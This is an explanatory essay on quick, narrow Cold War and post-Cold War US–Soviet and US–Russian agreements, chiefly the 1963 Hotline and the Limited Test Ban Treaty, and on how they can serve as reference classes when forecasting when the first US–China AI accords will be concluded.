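# Quickly Concluded Narrow US–Soviet and US–Russian Agreements, 1963–2002, and Their Use in Forecasting US–China AI Accords

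## What a quick, narrow agreement is

Between 1963 and 2002 the United States concluded security agreements with the Soviet Union and, after 1991, with Russia. The best known are the large nuclear treaties, which took years to negotiate. One of these, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) says that progress on the strategic agreements was often slow and depended on the general state of US–Soviet relations.

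Washington and Moscow settled some smaller matters in weeks or months, by some counts. They set up a teleprinter link between their capitals (the Hotline, 1963) and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests except underground (the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963). They agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea (the Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972). Presidents George H. W. Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin announced matching cuts, mainly in short-range nuclear weapons (the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 and 1992). George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty of five short articles on warhead numbers (the Moscow Treaty, 2002).

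This difference affects forecasts of how soon the United States and China will conclude their first accords on artificial intelligence. A forecaster who takes the large treaties as the precedent will expect a wait of years, while one who takes the small agreements may expect a result within months. Neither forecast is very useful without a clear rule for sorting agreements into the two groups, because the field uses its terms loosely enough that two people can disagree about the date simply by having different documents in mind.

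### Limiting weapons and building confidence

"Arms control" is the broadest term. The Congressional Research Service uses a definition that covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. President Kennedy (1963) used the term in this broad sense on the day his envoy signed the Hotline memorandum, calling it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" even though it removed no weapons.

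An arms-limitation treaty goes further by capping, cutting or banning weapons, and it usually includes definitions, counting rules and some means of checking compliance. START, the standard example, allowed each country 6,000 "accountable" warheads, meaning warheads counted under agreed rules. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* (2022) explains that the strategic treaties before 2002 also specified how each side had to destroy missiles and launchers, so that it could not quickly put the warheads back into service. The two delegations can disagree about each of these rules.

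A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding or accident but, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of anyone's forces. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, the US and Soviet navies promised to stay out of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to warn vessels when submarines were exercising nearby.

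Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Methods range from "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors a country operates by itself, to inspectors who visit the other side's bases. Because a country can use its own sensors, an agreement can be verifiable even if its text doesn't mention verification. Whether an agreement requires a new inspection system matters to a forecaster because the parties would have to negotiate that system too. Verification was among the problems that prolonged the test-ban talks, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

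### Three legal forms

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. In US law, the word covers only agreements that two-thirds of the Senate must approve before the president can ratify them, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains. The Limited Test Ban Treaty went through that procedure.

An executive agreement binds the country too, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds vote. His authority may come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements take this form. The Hotline agreement is one example. Its title, "memorandum of understanding", can suggest something less binding, but it bound both governments from the day their representatives signed it.

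A political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service calls it a non-binding instrument and notes that governments may still have significant moral and political incentives to comply. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political commitments. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, either country could abandon its pledges without notifying the other. The initiatives were also reciprocal unilateral measures, in which each side announced its own steps and invited the other to match them, with no negotiated text. Bush said in 1991 that he would go ahead whether or not Moscow followed.

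The event being forecast depends on which forms of agreement count. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A forecaster who accepts political commitments might count that as an early accord bearing on AI, but one who requires a binding text would not.

An agreement's content also affects the legal form it needs. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section bars the executive branch from obligating the country to reduce or limit its forces "in a militarily significant manner" unless it uses the treaty power or has authority from Congress. A communication link creates no such obligation, so a president can agree to one alone. A pledge that the president can take back does not obviously create one either, and George H. W. Bush withdrew whole classes of nuclear weapons from service in 1991 without a Senate vote.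 A binding cap on missiles can create one. Even a narrow agreement may go to the Senate, as the test ban and the Moscow Treaty did. Russia had insisted on a formal document for the Moscow Treaty, which the George W. Bush administration had not originally wanted.

### What makes an agreement narrow

A narrow agreement deals with one limited matter, requires neither side to give up forces it wants to keep, and sets up no new inspection system. The term describes an agreement's content and is not a legal category. The definition leaves out speed, so a narrow agreement can be slow. If speed were included, narrow agreements would be quick by definition, and a forecaster could learn nothing from the statement that they are quick.

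The Hotline and Incidents at Sea agreements easily meet this definition and are also confidence-building measures. The other three are harder to classify.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty counts as narrow, though less clearly than the Hotline does. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Because states test in order to develop weapons, the ban affects the weapons themselves, which makes the treaty more than a confidence-building measure. But it did not require anyone to dismantle a warhead, and it allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the testing state's territory. The text that the National Archives reproduces has no article on inspection.

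The Moscow Treaty required each country to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Read literally, that makes it an arms-limitation treaty, but it is also narrow because the limit demanded so little. The treaty text, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* (2002), refers back to reductions that both presidents had already announced and lets each country decide the make-up of its own forces. The Arms Control Association adds that neither side had to destroy any warheads or missiles, that each could store as many warheads as it liked, and that they relied on START's existing inspections for verification. The wording would support a forecaster who preferred to class it with the large treaties. A US–China accord that wrote existing plans into a binding text would be similarly hard to classify.

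The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives fit the definition worst. Bush said his measures touched "every aspect of our nuclear forces", and they covered artillery shells, the alert status of bombers, two missile programmes and the command structure, which are hard to call one limited matter. It is also unclear whether everyone was content to lose these weapons. A US Joint Staff study had found nuclear artillery expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete, but the Pentagon's policy staff fought its recommendation to scrap the shells, and Corin reports that the final package cut deeper than the Joint Chiefs had advocated. Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) reports that many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine, and that Gorbachev's circle had to persuade them.

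The initiatives fit the definition only if "forces it wants to keep" means the forces that the deciding leader wants to keep, rather than those that every office beneath him wants to keep. On that reading, they fit because each president chose his own cuts and gave up weapons he was ready to lose. No one set up inspections. A narrow agreement can still produce large cuts. By Corin's account, the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons out of service.

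The Congressional Research Service says that Cold War agreements in general rarely forced either side to accept significant changes in its planned nuclear forces. If that is right, even the big treaties mostly required no unwanted sacrifices, so that condition separates them less clearly from the quick, narrow agreements. The definition then depends more on its other two conditions, a single limited subject and no new inspection system, neither of which START meets.

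### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set, or how long it took.

Suppose a householder is having a kitchen tap replaced and wants to know whether she will have water by evening. She asks ten neighbours who hired a plumber for the same job, and nine of them had water by evening, so her base rate is nine in ten. If she had asked about every plumbing job on the street, including full bathroom refits, the rate might have been four in ten. The calculation is easy, but the right figure depends on whether her job really is just a tap replacement, and on whether she also asked the neighbours whose plumber never turned up.

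The phrase "the first US–China AI accord" could describe agreements as different as the Hotline and START. A line for reporting AI accidents would resemble the Hotline, while a cap on the training of large models, with inspectors in data centres, would resemble START.

### When the clock starts and stops

How long an agreement took depends on the start and end points chosen, and most agreements have several possible ones. The start point may be the first proposal or the opening of talks. The United States proposed the Incidents at Sea talks well before the Soviet Union accepted, and more time passed before the delegations met, so the agreement looks quick when measured from the opening of talks but not from the proposal.

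Even the first proposal can be hard to identify. The US and Soviet governments both included better communication between leaders in their drafts for general disarmament. Later, after the Cuban missile crisis, a US working paper proposed a direct communications link as a separate measure. The historical note to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) records all of these steps, and a forecaster could defend treating any of them as the first proposal.

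*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett 2025), which draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and a review of ten treaties, concludes that most arms control treaties rest on technical and legal work done long before formal talks. That work is then used when a political opening comes. Counting from the start of talks omits it, so nearly every treaty looks faster than it was. A sensible start point matches the stage the present case has reached. If two governments are already negotiating, the time earlier governments took to begin talks is not relevant.

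The end point may be signature, entry into force (the date from which the agreement binds its parties) or the day the arrangement starts operating. Some executive agreements enter into force on the day they are signed. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972) gives 25 May 1972 for both. A treaty enters into force only after ratification, if at all. The United States and Russia signed a second START treaty in 1993, but it never entered into force. The Hotline memorandum took effect at once but only committed the two governments to establish the link "as soon as technically feasible", so the agreement was binding before the line existed. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no signature or entry into force, so the end point has to be either the announcements or the later withdrawal of the weapons.

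| Agreement | Year | Legal form | What each side undertook | Verification of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | Executive agreement | To keep its end of a direct link working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government | None |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Treaty | To carry out no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and none underground that spread debris abroad | None |
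| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | Executive agreement | To avoid collisions, dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks, and to give notice of hazards | None, but annual review meetings |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 1991–1992 | Political commitments, as reciprocal unilateral measures | To withdraw most types of short-range nuclear weapon, destroy many of them, and take bombers off alert | None |
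| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Treaty | To reduce strategic warheads to 1,700–2,200 by the end of 2012, with forces of its own choosing | None; the parties relied on START |

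## An agreement to communicate: the 1963 Hotline

According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), the Hotline agreement was the first bilateral arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow. Negotiators in Geneva finished it eleven weeks after Moscow accepted the idea, which was by then at least five years old.

### Proposals before the missile crisis

In 1954 the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack, according to the State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A conference of experts discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 but recessed without conclusive results. Neither effort dealt mainly with a link between leaders. People outside government pressed for one. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, credit the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor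 of the American magazine *Parade*, with first proposing the idea to US officials in 1958.

Gorkin raised the idea of a hotline in 1960 with both the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both expressed interest. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, later advised him to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody proposed one there. The weblog article *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) also reports some resistance in Washington, where military officers and diplomats disliked the thought of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs.

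Both governments then included the idea in their rival disarmament drafts. The American outline of April 1962 called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general, and in July the Soviet delegation added a similar clause to its own draft. But the Soviet clause could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet programme, so this modest point of agreement had to wait until the two sides settled all their differences.

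### How long messages took in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis made the need for faster communication urgent. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement. The Chicago radio station WBEZ gives the same figure but includes translation. Before the White House finished its reply, Moscow sent a second, tougher message. Kennedy and his advisers then had two contradictory letters and, according to Miller, made decisions while speculating about what Moscow intended. According to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020), Khrushchev broadcast a reply over Radio Moscow on 27 October because the diplomatic route would have taken too long.

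A teletype link could remove most of this delay. At 66 words a minute, the speed the weblog article gives for the Hotline's teletype, a 3,000-word message would take about 45 minutes to arrive, and someone would still have to translate it.

### From proposal to first message

On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva. It listed several measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, including a communications link between capitals. Unlike the disarmament plans, the paper offered its measures either as a group or separately, so the Soviet Union could accept the link without the others.

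Moscow took nearly four months to agree. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced his government's acceptance at a plenary session. The announcement surprised Washington, according to Miller, who relies on the memoir of Mason Willrich, the official who drafted the US delegation's instructions. American officials attributed the change to the missile crisis.

Tsarapkin and his US counterpart, Charles Stelle, opened direct talks on 9 April, as the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* reported that day. Britain wanted to join as a third partner, as Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* describes, but the agreement stayed bilateral. Stelle and Tsarapkin signed it on 20 June.

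Getting the equipment working took another ten weeks. On 13 July the United States sent four sets of teleprinters to Moscow on the plane carrying Averell Harriman, who was going there to negotiate the test ban signed that summer. The Soviet machines reached Washington on 20 August, and on 30 August the operators exchanged their first test messages. The American operators sent the typists' sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, and the Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of Moscow's setting sun.

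The agreement was reached a little over six months after the working paper, and more than half of that time was spent waiting for Moscow's answer. A forecaster who counted from the American disarmament outline of April 1962 would get 14 months, or about five years if counting from Schelling's and Gorkin's proposals.

### What the memorandum and its annex required

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* is only three paragraphs long. Most of the detail is in its annex, which deals with engineering and money.

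Messages travelled over a duplex telegraph wire, so both ends could send at the same time. The wire ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, carried the operators' service traffic, and both terminals had to be able to switch to it promptly if the wire failed. A bulldozer operator cut the wire near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

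The hotline carried text, never voice, despite the red telephone of popular films. Early proposals were for a telephone, but Simon and Simon explain that a live call could have increased the risk of war through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts or mistranslation. Text gave each leader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient. Another reason for using text was that engineers in the 1960s could hardly encrypt speech well enough for conversations at this level.

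The two governments could encrypt text very well. The coding machine compared each binary digit of the message with the matching digit on a random tape, and sent a 0 where the two agreed and a 1 where they differed. At the other end, a machine with an identical tape reversed the operation. Nobody can break this code if the tape is random and secret and the operators never reuse it. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it sent, and its embassy in the other capital delivered them. A Norwegian company sold the machines commercially for about $1,000 each, so neither government had to show the other its own secret methods.

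The two governments divided the costs almost symmetrically. Each gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet, with a year's supply of spare parts. The Soviet Union bought the coding machines for its terminal from the United States. The United States paid to lease the wire from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the section between Helsinki and Moscow, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki equally. Each paid for its own transmissions on the radio circuit.

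### What the text left open

The memorandum provides for a link "for use in time of emergency" but does not define an emergency. The Americans had wanted to leave the term undefined. In their working paper of December 1962, they wrote that listing in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link seemed neither necessary nor desirable. They suggested reserving it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but added that other uses would not make it less effective. The memorandum also does not oblige a leader to send or answer a message.

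It also does not specify where in each capital the terminal should be. The United States put its main terminal in the Pentagon. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara discovered this only in June 1967, when the first Soviet message arrived, and ordered a connection to the White House. A photograph caption in TT's *Washington Moscow Hotline* mentions a direct relay to the White House, which does not quite fit this account. The annex left operating instructions and the possible addition of a second wire for the two sides to settle later.

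The vague wording spared the negotiators an argument in 1963, but some of these gaps caused trouble later. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter used the link to try to advance talks on limiting strategic weapons. The Soviets disliked receiving a personal message from him this way and considered it an improper use. Simon and Simon (2024), who studied the hotline correspondence between Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, conclude that repeated violations eroded the unwritten norms for using the link.

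### The upgrades

| Change | Opening step | Agreement | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletype by cable and radio | US working paper, December 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 30 August 1963 |
| Two satellite circuits | Working group at the strategic arms talks | 30 September 1971 | January 1978 |
| Facsimile | Reagan's proposal, May 1983 | 17 July 1984 | 1986 |
| Update of the facsimile agreement | Not documented | Exchange of notes, 24 June 1988 | Not documented |

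The 1971 agreement added one circuit through the commercial Intelsat satellites and another through the Soviet Molniya system. The two governments kept the cable as a backup and closed the radio circuit once the satellites were working. On the day they signed the 1971 agreement, they also signed one on nuclear accidents. It partly filled the gap left in 1963 because, as Miller notes, it specified some of the circumstances in which they would use the Hotline.

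The satellite circuits took more than six years to enter service. Both countries needed ground stations, and severe winter weather led the Soviets to build an additional one near Lvov. If a forecaster counts an agreement as finished only when the system begins operating, the original Hotline still qualifies as quick, but this upgrade does not.

In 1983, after a study ordered by Congress, President Ronald Reagan proposed adding facsimile machines to the hotline. The two sides met four times between August 1983 and July 1984, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The talks continued despite Able Archer, a NATO exercise between the first and second rounds that led the Soviets to think the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Under the resulting *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), the Americans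 supplied the machines and the Soviets paid for their share. The machines let leaders send maps and charts. The operators turned off the teletype circuits in 1988, and the link has carried e-mail since 2008.

### Documented uses

Washington reportedly first used the link on 22 November 1963, the day of Kennedy's assassination. However, Simon and Simon treat the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967 as the first of 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War. The 1967 episode is also the best documented.

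The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent his first message on 5 June, the day the fighting began. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. None was longer than 500 words, and the Soviet ones averaged 99. The early messages dealt mostly with arranging a ceasefire. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson used the link to assure Kosygin that the American forces heading to the scene were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the assurance on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

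The exchange on 10 June was more dangerous. Israel was still fighting in Syria, a Soviet ally, and Kosygin warned that Moscow might act independently and that this could lead to a clash. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria but kept his replies over the link conciliatory. Israel finished capturing the Golan Heights that day and stopped.

During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon sent each other 30 messages, only eight of them by Hotline. They used it on 23 October, when a ceasefire was failing, and again on 26 and 27 October, after the United States had raised its military alert. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* also lists uses of the Hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the threat of a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1981 and the Israeli invasion of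 Lebanon in 1982.

According to a 2025 essay published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, a message Moscow sent over the hotline in 1984 prevented Washington from misreading a stray Soviet missile launch. Two years later, Mikhail Gorbachev used the link to send Ronald Reagan a long handwritten letter.

### Did the link help?

A channel may change little when leaders do not want to talk. In the three weeks before the 1967 war, as Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, nobody used the Hotline. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged letters by ordinary diplomatic means, and Kosygin left the last one, of 28 May, unanswered. Nobody used the Hotline during Able Archer either, or in November 1979, when a false alarm at the US air defence command indicated a full Soviet nuclear strike. A historian interviewed for DW's *Ukraine war* doubted that any hotline could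 help in that conflict, because contact between the two countries' armed forces and diplomats had almost ceased. Even so, Washington and Moscow agreed on a new de-escalation line early in the war, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022).

Leaders may also use the Hotline to threaten. Henry Kissinger wrote that in 1971 he helped draft a Hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Carter said that he sent his toughest message as president over the link after the invasion of Afghanistan. Miller, who defends the Hotline, accepts that it made the 1967 crisis worse at one point. Simon and Simon call the link a poor channel for crisis negotiation because it moves faster than the diplomats. In 1967, leaders did not take account of an important meeting between officials because the report of it came by a slower route.

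By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the Hotline, so the delays of October 1962 can't explain why leaders kept using it. In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon argue that after Khrushchev deceived Kennedy about the missiles in Cuba through the existing channels, leaders needed one in which they could take each other's word, at least during a crisis. They say the Hotline, as a private link between leaders, came to serve that purpose. As evidence, they note that Kosygin's letter of 27 May 1967 was full of accusations, whereas his first Hotline messages proposed that the two powers work together.

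But more than the channel changed between those messages. War had broken out and Moscow's allies were losing, so Kosygin had good reason to want American help with a ceasefire whichever channel he used. The article also examines only two crises, both of which the superpowers managed successfully, so it cannot show how similar crises would have gone without the link. Simon and Simon acknowledge that Soviet sources are scarce and that other factors, such as deterrence and control over allies, also help explain the outcomes.

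The *Liberty* exchange is better evidence because Johnson sent a message to prevent a specific misunderstanding, and Moscow's reaction is on record. Kosygin also told the Egyptian ambassador that the United States was not taking part in the war. He cited Johnson's word, but he also cited Soviet intelligence, which had seen nothing unusual. The link probably reduced confusion that week, but nobody can show that it prevented a war between the superpowers.

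Miller defends the Hotline by comparing it to an insurance policy, which is worth having even if its owner never makes a claim. The Hotline costs little, and leaders may not be able to set up a reliable channel once a crisis has begun. He also draws on Schelling, who thought leaders might need a link most after fighting had started, to agree on limits or to stop a war that neither side had intended.

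Miller acknowledges a weakness in this last argument. The strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the link would not survive a nuclear exchange, which is when Schelling's negotiators would need it. Ball thought this was a reason to build a better one, since the cost was "virtually insignificant". A link that might not work after the worst accidents is still worth its small cost, but it is worth less than its advocates claimed in 1963.

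The link has survived every downturn in relations, perhaps because it is useful. Clingendael's paper suggests another reason, arguing that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis. The link could have lasted for either reason without settling anything. Kennedy hoped in 1963 that "other more encompassing measures" would follow, but Schelling was still complaining in 1984 that few preparations for calming a crisis had been built on it.

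The insurance argument seems to me the wrong basis for a forecast, because it is about whether a link is worth having, not whether governments will agree to one.

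## An agreement that left out the disputed part: the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

The American envoy Averell Harriman spent ten days in Moscow in July 1963 negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban for eight years but had never agreed on how to check for secret underground tests. They reached agreement quickly once they left underground tests out of the ban.

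Moscow first proposed a test ban in May 1955, in a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, treat the plan as propaganda, because Washington's commitments in Europe ruled out closing its bases there.

Public pressure for a ban grew because of fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion in the open air. In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equal to about 15 million tons of TNT, when its scientists had expected 8 million. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of the crew. The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

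### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Other countries can usually detect an explosion in the open air because its debris drifts across borders. A small underground explosion is harder to identify, since on a distant seismograph it can look like an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted on-site inspections. According to recollections ADST collected from diplomats, this meant sending a team to the site of a suspicious tremor.

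In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide which tremors to inspect. Even so, the report encouraged President Eisenhower to negotiate. Talks began in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no full-scale tests for nearly three years.

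The scientific agreement lasted only a few months. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that, according to new data from American underground tests, many more earthquakes than expected would be hard to tell from explosions. The Soviet delegation called this a "diversion" and refused to reopen the technical questions. It was right to doubt the figures, because the US Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The office's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

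Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying, with some reason, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country. The Soviet Union had also vastly exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver, according to the JFK Library, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

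At first Moscow wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the governments fix a number of visits in advance, so that nobody would have to vote on them. He gave no figure but wrote that "no large number would be necessary". By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had almost finished a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt to those as well. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt, and they were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the leaders lost their chance to complete the treaty.

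### How many inspections a year

American officials wanted enough inspections to make cheating too risky, though they did not expect to catch every secret test. In June 1959 they discussed 100 a year, which John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought slightly too few. By the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20, enough to visit about a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, while Moscow usually offered three.

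Both sides later changed their positions. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that Washington had lowered its demand to seven inspections. Burr and Montford add that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if Moscow agreed on how the inspections would work.

| Period | United States, inspections a year | Soviet Union, inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
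| Early 1960s | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, with 5 or 6 possible | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | No figure put forward | None |

A misunderstanding made the last part of this bargaining harder. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting an American "offer" of two to four inspections, which Washington said it had never made. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten inspections, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes. His aide confirmed those figures, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower ones.

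By early 1963 the two governments may have been only two inspections apart, but they had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the test ban, recalled telling the Soviets in secret talks that Washington would discuss numbers once they described what inspectors could do. The Soviets wanted Washington to accept three inspections first. Goodby thought the Senate would probably reject a treaty with only three inspections, though it might accept five if the inspectors had enough freedom.

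### A draft that needed no inspectors

A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water would avoid this argument, because each country could watch for such tests with its own equipment and nobody would need to visit Soviet territory. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, recalled military officers arguing that the Soviets might still cheat by testing behind the moon.

The idea was several years old by 1963. McCone proposed banning only atmospheric tests in January 1959. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, objected that Moscow could then break off the talks and leave Washington with the blame. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, worried that allowing any tests would give new nuclear powers a loophole. Eisenhower nevertheless offered an atmospheric ban that April, and Kennedy and Macmillan offered one in September 1961. Moscow refused both times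 and said it wanted all tests to stop.

In the summer of 1962 Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafted a treaty covering the three environments, and went through five drafts with the British before showing it to the Pentagon. On 27 August the Western delegations presented two treaties in Geneva, one banning all tests, with required inspections, and one banning tests in the three environments, without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

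Leaving out underground tests would also have solved the inspection problem in 1959, so this alone can't explain why Moscow agreed in 1963. Relations between the leaders had changed. At the end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about renewing work on arms control. In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted.

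On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let its newspapers print it. Khrushchev later told Harriman it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, because it avoided the question of inspections. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

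China may also have influenced the Soviet decision. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties were quarrelling openly, and China was preparing to test its first bomb. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, on 18 July Harriman reported his theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign in order to isolate Beijing. This was a guess, and Khrushchev avoided the subject when Harriman raised it. But at a reception that month, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador that Moscow needed the treaty so that when the Chinese exploded a bomb, it could "call them to account".

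### Ten days in Moscow

On 10 July, Kennedy instructed Harriman to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and to settle for the three environments if necessary. He also asked Harriman to find out what the Soviets thought about the spread of nuclear weapons. Harriman stopped in London on the way. *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Harriman, 1963) records that Macmillan agreed to try for a test ban "untied to other issues". Lord Hailsham, the minister who led the British side, had instructions to accept any three-environment ban that Washington and Moscow agreed on.

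The inspection dispute ended at the first meeting, on 15 July. Khrushchev said he would not allow any inspections, even the two or three he had accepted before. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice, not the bacon. Khrushchev then said he was ready to sign a ban in the three environments. Harriman and Hailsham said their governments would have preferred a full ban but would accept this one.

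Each side had brought a draft. The Soviet draft named France, which was already testing nuclear weapons, as a party. Harriman and Hailsham objected that they could not speak for the French government, which was not at the talks, and Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference. The next day Gromyko accepted much of the longer Western draft, including a ban on underground tests that spread radioactive debris abroad, but he objected to two of its provisions.

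The Western draft allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering in the atmosphere, in space and under water if all the original parties agreed. Gromyko said that a treaty that already exempted underground tests did not need another exemption. The draft also let a country withdraw if another country's test threatened its security. Gromyko thought such a clause would make a bad impression, and Hailsham conceded that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But Gromyko had already said that Moscow would reconsider its position if France kept testing, and Harriman wanted a way out if China began. *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records that Harriman wanted wording broad enough to cover China without naming any country.

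Washington authorised Harriman to give up the first provision, on peaceful explosions, in exchange for the second. On 17 July he tried to keep a narrower version of it and failed. Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Gromyko then seemed to accept the trade.

The wording took several more days. Moscow proposed letting any party leave on 90 days' notice for any reason. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* shows that George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Senate would approve a commitment so easy to abandon. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought Moscow wanted the treaty and would give way if the Americans waited. Rusk agreed in his guidance to the delegation (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*) that Harriman "should sit tight".

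The Soviets gave way. Article IV, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1964), lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, but only if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Each party judges for itself whether such events have occurred.

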